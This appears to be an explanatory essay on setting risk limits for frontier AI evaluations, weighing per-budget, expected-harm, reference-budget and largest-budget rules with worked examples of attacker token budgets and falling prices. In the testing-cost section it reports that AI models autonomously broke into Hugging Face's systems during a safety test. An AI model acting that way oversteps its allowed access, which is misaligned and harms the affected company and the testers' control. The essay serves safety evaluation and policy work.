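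Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also built around capability levels, which are hard to interpret without a budget. Developers have used different budgets for different dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one developer reported pass@12 for hacking exercises but often pass@1 for tests of self-improvement. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@12 is 72%. A 50% threshold would then classify the same skill as dangerous in hacking but safe in self-improvement.

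### Triggers for scrutiny and limits on risk

The legal compute thresholds determine which models and developers get extra scrutiny, not how much risk is acceptable. If a compute threshold is too low, a developer has to run tests and publish reports for a harmless model, whereas a risk limit that is too strict may force the developer to withhold a useful model or add safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users.

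It therefore makes sense for a trigger to respond to danger at any plausible budget, even one that few people can afford. Ord values compute thresholds because they single out a handful of systems without burdening the rest, and a developer can calculate training compute before testing anything. SB 53 gives weight to the same advantages. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

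*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use this to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds because risk is harder to estimate. Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit requires an assumption about budgets, because a model that can't carry out an attack with 10 million tokens may be able to with 100 million.

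### An example with three groups of attackers

Suppose that a model can help attackers cause serious harm that they couldn't cause without it. An attacker who spends 1 million tokens never succeeds, one who spends 10 million succeeds 1% of the time, and one who spends 100 million succeeds 40% of the time. Of all attackers, 90% can afford only 1 million tokens, 9% can afford 10 million, and 1% can afford 100 million. If all of them spend as much as they can, the expected harm per attacker is

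0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0049, or 0.49%.

The model meets an aggregate risk limit of 1% but fails a 10% limit applied at each budget, because its risk at 100 million tokens is four times that limit.

An average per attacker also leaves out the number of attackers. With 1,000 attackers in these proportions, we would expect about five successes, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%. If a single success could kill thousands of people, a limit of 1% per attacker would be far too loose. An aggregate limit should therefore apply to the expected number of successes, the average multiplied by the number of attackers. The rest of the example uses the average only to keep the numbers simple.

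### Four ways to set the limit

One option is to limit the risk at every plausible budget. This requires no forecast of who will attack or how much they can spend, and falling prices can't turn a pass into a fail if the tested range is wide enough. McFadyen and colleagues give a reason to look at both ends of the range: results at large budgets show what well-funded actors could do, and results at small ones show what everyone else could do. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes plotting risk against the computation an attack requires, instead of reporting success after a fixed number of queries.

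It is difficult to decide which budgets are plausible. If the range extends to what a government could spend, it may include actors who could cause the harm without the model. Limiting only the risk that the model adds, as in the example, avoids counting harm they would have caused anyway. But estimating the added risk is harder than measuring whether the model succeeds.

A limit on expected harm accounts for how many people can use each budget. Suppose one model succeeds 11% of the time at 100 million tokens and never at smaller budgets, while another succeeds 9% of the time at every budget. A 10% limit at each budget rejects the first and accepts the second, although the second would cause about 80 times as much harm. Large budgets also restrict how many attacks can happen at once. Ord makes the general point that if each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run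 only 1% as many tasks.

But the result depends on weights that nobody knows precisely. In the three-group example, the model would fail the 1% limit if 2.3% of attackers, rather than 1%, could afford 100 million tokens and the share at the lowest budget fell to match. An evaluator would need very good information about attackers to tell 1% from 2.3%.

The weights in the example are also unrealistic at current token prices. In AISI's cyber tests, no run with 50 million tokens cost more than $60. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost at most $120, which most serious attackers could pay. Skill, access to the model and fear of detection probably limit them more than price does. The example is more realistic for budgets of thousands or millions of dollars.

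Attackers may also find more money if an attack is profitable. Suppose that a million tokens cost $1, a successful attack is worth $10,000, and the chance of success is 1% with 10 million tokens and 40% with 100 million. Spending $10 then gives an expected profit of $90, while spending $100 gives $3,900, so an attacker with only $10 has a strong reason to find another $90. Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* stresses this incentive and recommends that safety claims state the attacker's budget and the other conditions under which they hold. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that about $36 of computing time could improve an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. Hacking suits this kind of spending because attackers usually know at once whether an attempt has worked.

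A third approach is to test every model at one reference budget. The results are comparable between developers and over time, and a small evaluator can afford to check them. Developers also know in advance what test their models have to pass. SB 53 calls for these same qualities in a compute threshold. But a risk limit set at one fixed budget can miss most of the danger. In the example, the risk at a reference budget of 10 million tokens is 1%. That figure stays the same however cheap tokens become, and developers could tune their safeguards for that budget alone.

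AISI's planned "minimum informative budgets" would make the reference budget depend on the model. This should avoid tests that stop long before the model's abilities level off. But even when a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks, it may still make the model more reliable on tasks it can already do, and the risk depends on both task difficulty and reliability.

Finally, evaluators could test only at the largest budget an adversary could afford. If more compute never makes an attack less likely to succeed, a model that passes at that budget also passes at every smaller one, and evaluators don't have to estimate how many attackers can afford each budget. Brown made a related proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. Brown wants evaluators to report curves of performance against compute, and preparedness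 frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". That is less extreme than preparing for the richest conceivable attacker, but it leaves open how to decide what is realistic.

The table applies the four rules to the example and three variations. The limit is 1% for expected harm and 10% for the other rules. The reference budget is 10 million tokens, and the largest is 100 million.

| Risk at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens | Every budget | Expected harm | Reference budget | Largest budget |
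|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 1%, 40% | Fail | Pass (0.49%) | Pass | Fail |
| The same, after prices fall tenfold | Fail | Fail (4.9%) | Pass | Fail |
| 0%, 30%, 5% | Fail | Fail (2.8%) | Fail | Pass |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | Pass | Fail (9%) | Pass | Pass |

### Falling prices

The second row assumes that every attacker can afford ten times as many tokens and that the risk stays at 40% above 100 million. The largest group now has a 1% chance of success and the other two have a 40% chance, so the expected harm is

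0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.049, or 4.9%.

The model hasn't changed, but it now fails the aggregate limit by a wide margin. After another tenfold drop, everyone could afford 100 million tokens, and the expected harm would be 40%.

Such drops may not take long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold drop takes about 11 months and a hundredfold drop about 22. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a well-known set of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold a year, which would shorten the tenfold drop to about six months.

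Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is very sensitive to the method. A weighted average gives a decline of 32,000-fold a year, mostly because of o1, an early reasoning model that was unusually expensive to run. Excluding the score level that o1 distorts reduces this to 27-fold a year.

These figures also track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a newer and more efficient one, so the price of using one particular model may fall more slowly. A company that runs a model only on its own servers sets the price and can restrict access when the risk grows. It can't do this with an open model that people have already downloaded, which will become cheaper to run as chips and software improve. An aggregate limit for open models should therefore use the prices expected over several years.

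Even for other models, a yearly review may be too slow. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, although they must also publish assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. A developer that expects prices to fall tenfold before the next review could apply the aggregate limit using the lower prices it expects, and the model in the example would then fail immediately.

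### When the largest budget isn't the most dangerous

In the third row, the risk rises to 30% at 10 million tokens, then falls to 5% at 100 million. This could happen if the model loses track of its task in very long runs, or if a monitoring system has more time to notice the attack. A test at 100 million tokens alone would miss most of the danger. In experiments on real models by Zaremba and colleagues, attacks sometimes became more successful and then less so as the attacked model reasoned for longer.

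Ruiloba Portilla found that in most half-year periods, the run that used the most tokens didn't get the highest score. The comparison is between different models, which makes it weaker evidence about how extra tokens affect any one model. A mediocre model that writes a lot can produce this pattern even if every model improves with more tokens.

Attackers can avoid some of these declines. An attacker with a budget of 100 million tokens can stop at 10 million, where the risk is 30%, or split the budget into ten runs of 10 million tokens each. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. The 5% figure describes only a single long run, so it greatly understates what an attacker can do with 100 million tokens.

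A test at the largest budget should therefore let the attacker stop early or divide the budget between attempts. The risk then can't fall as the budget grows, as long as attackers know which strategy works best and can recognize success. Hackers can usually tell whether an attack worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a biological weapon might not learn for weeks whether they work, and may have no way to choose the best of ten versions.

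Accidents are different because nobody chooses the budget in order to cause harm. If an agent is most likely to delete important files during medium-length runs, the expected damage depends on how often people use runs of that length. It is therefore appropriate to weight the risk at each budget by actual use. A test at the largest budget could be expensive and falsely reassuring, because it could miss the risk in medium-length runs. A cap at each budget is still useful because it protects a user whose runs are all medium-length.

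### The cost of testing

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers get far less time with new models before release than they used to, while the cost of compute has soared. Large budgets make testing even harder. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week.

Testing can also cause harm. Axios reports that OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July. Evaluators who give a model more time and tools to attack a simulated target may therefore have to spend more on containing it.

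Saving compute is a good reason to choose a small reference budget, but it hardly justifies testing only at the largest one. Adding runs at 1 million and 10 million tokens to a run at 100 million uses only 11% more tokens, and would reveal a peak at an intermediate budget.

If the largest budget is too expensive to test, the evaluator has to extrapolate. AISI is developing methods to forecast performance at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, but these methods can't reliably predict a sudden change. Someone who saw risks of 0% and 1% at the two smaller budgets in the example would have little reason to predict 40% at the next.

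The number of tokens an evaluation needs can depend as much on how strict the limit is as on the size of the budget. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 independent runs without a success. To show that it is below 1%, they need 299. At 100 million tokens per run, the total rises from 2.9 billion tokens to almost 30 billion.

### An aggregate limit with a cap at each budget

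An aggregate limit already caps the risk at each budget (at the limit divided by that budget's share of attackers), but this cap is often too weak to be useful. In the example, a 1% limit on expected harm caps the risk at 1.1% for the largest group and 11% for the middle one. For the group with 100 million tokens, the cap is 100%, so the aggregate limit would allow every attack by this group to succeed, which is the main reason to add a separate cap.

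A rule that combines a 1% limit on expected harm with a 10% cap at each budget would reject all four cases in the table. In the first case, the developer could add safeguards that reduce the risk at 100 million tokens from 40% to 10%. Expected harm would then be 0.19%, and the model would pass. After a tenfold price drop, expected harm would rise to 1.9%, and the model would fail the aggregate limit even though it still met the cap.

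The cap doesn't have to be the same at every budget. A regulator could choose a separate cap for each one, so that a model that meets all of them also meets the aggregate limit. Here is one possibility for the original example:

| Budget (tokens) | Share of attackers | Cap on risk | Runs needed without a success | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 0.5% | 598 | 0.6 billion |
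| 10 million | 9% | 3% | 99 | 1.0 billion |
| 100 million | 1% | 10% | 29 | 2.9 billion |

A model that exactly reached all three caps would have an expected harm of 0.82%, below the 1% limit. The tests need about 4.5 billion tokens in total, compared with 33 billion for a 1% cap at all three budgets. Most of the reduction comes from the looser cap at the largest budget, where each run uses the most tokens.

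A model that is only slightly safer than required can easily fail these tests. If its true risk at 100 million tokens is 5%, half the permitted level, it still has a 77% chance of at least one success in 29 runs. The evaluator could reduce false alarms by allowing a few successes in a larger number of runs, but this would cost more.

The looser cap is also acceptable only because few attackers can afford that budget and the harm is assumed to be limited. If an attack could kill thousands of people, a 10% chance of success might be intolerable even if only one attacker could attempt it. A regulator would then have to lower the cap at the largest budget and pay for many more runs, or require safeguards that don't depend on measuring such a small risk.

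The caps also have to change with prices. After a tenfold drop in prices, 90% of attackers could spend 10 million tokens and the rest at least 100 million, so the same caps would allow an expected harm of 3.7%. Lowering the caps to 0.6% at 10 million tokens and 4% at 100 million or more would reduce that to 0.94%.
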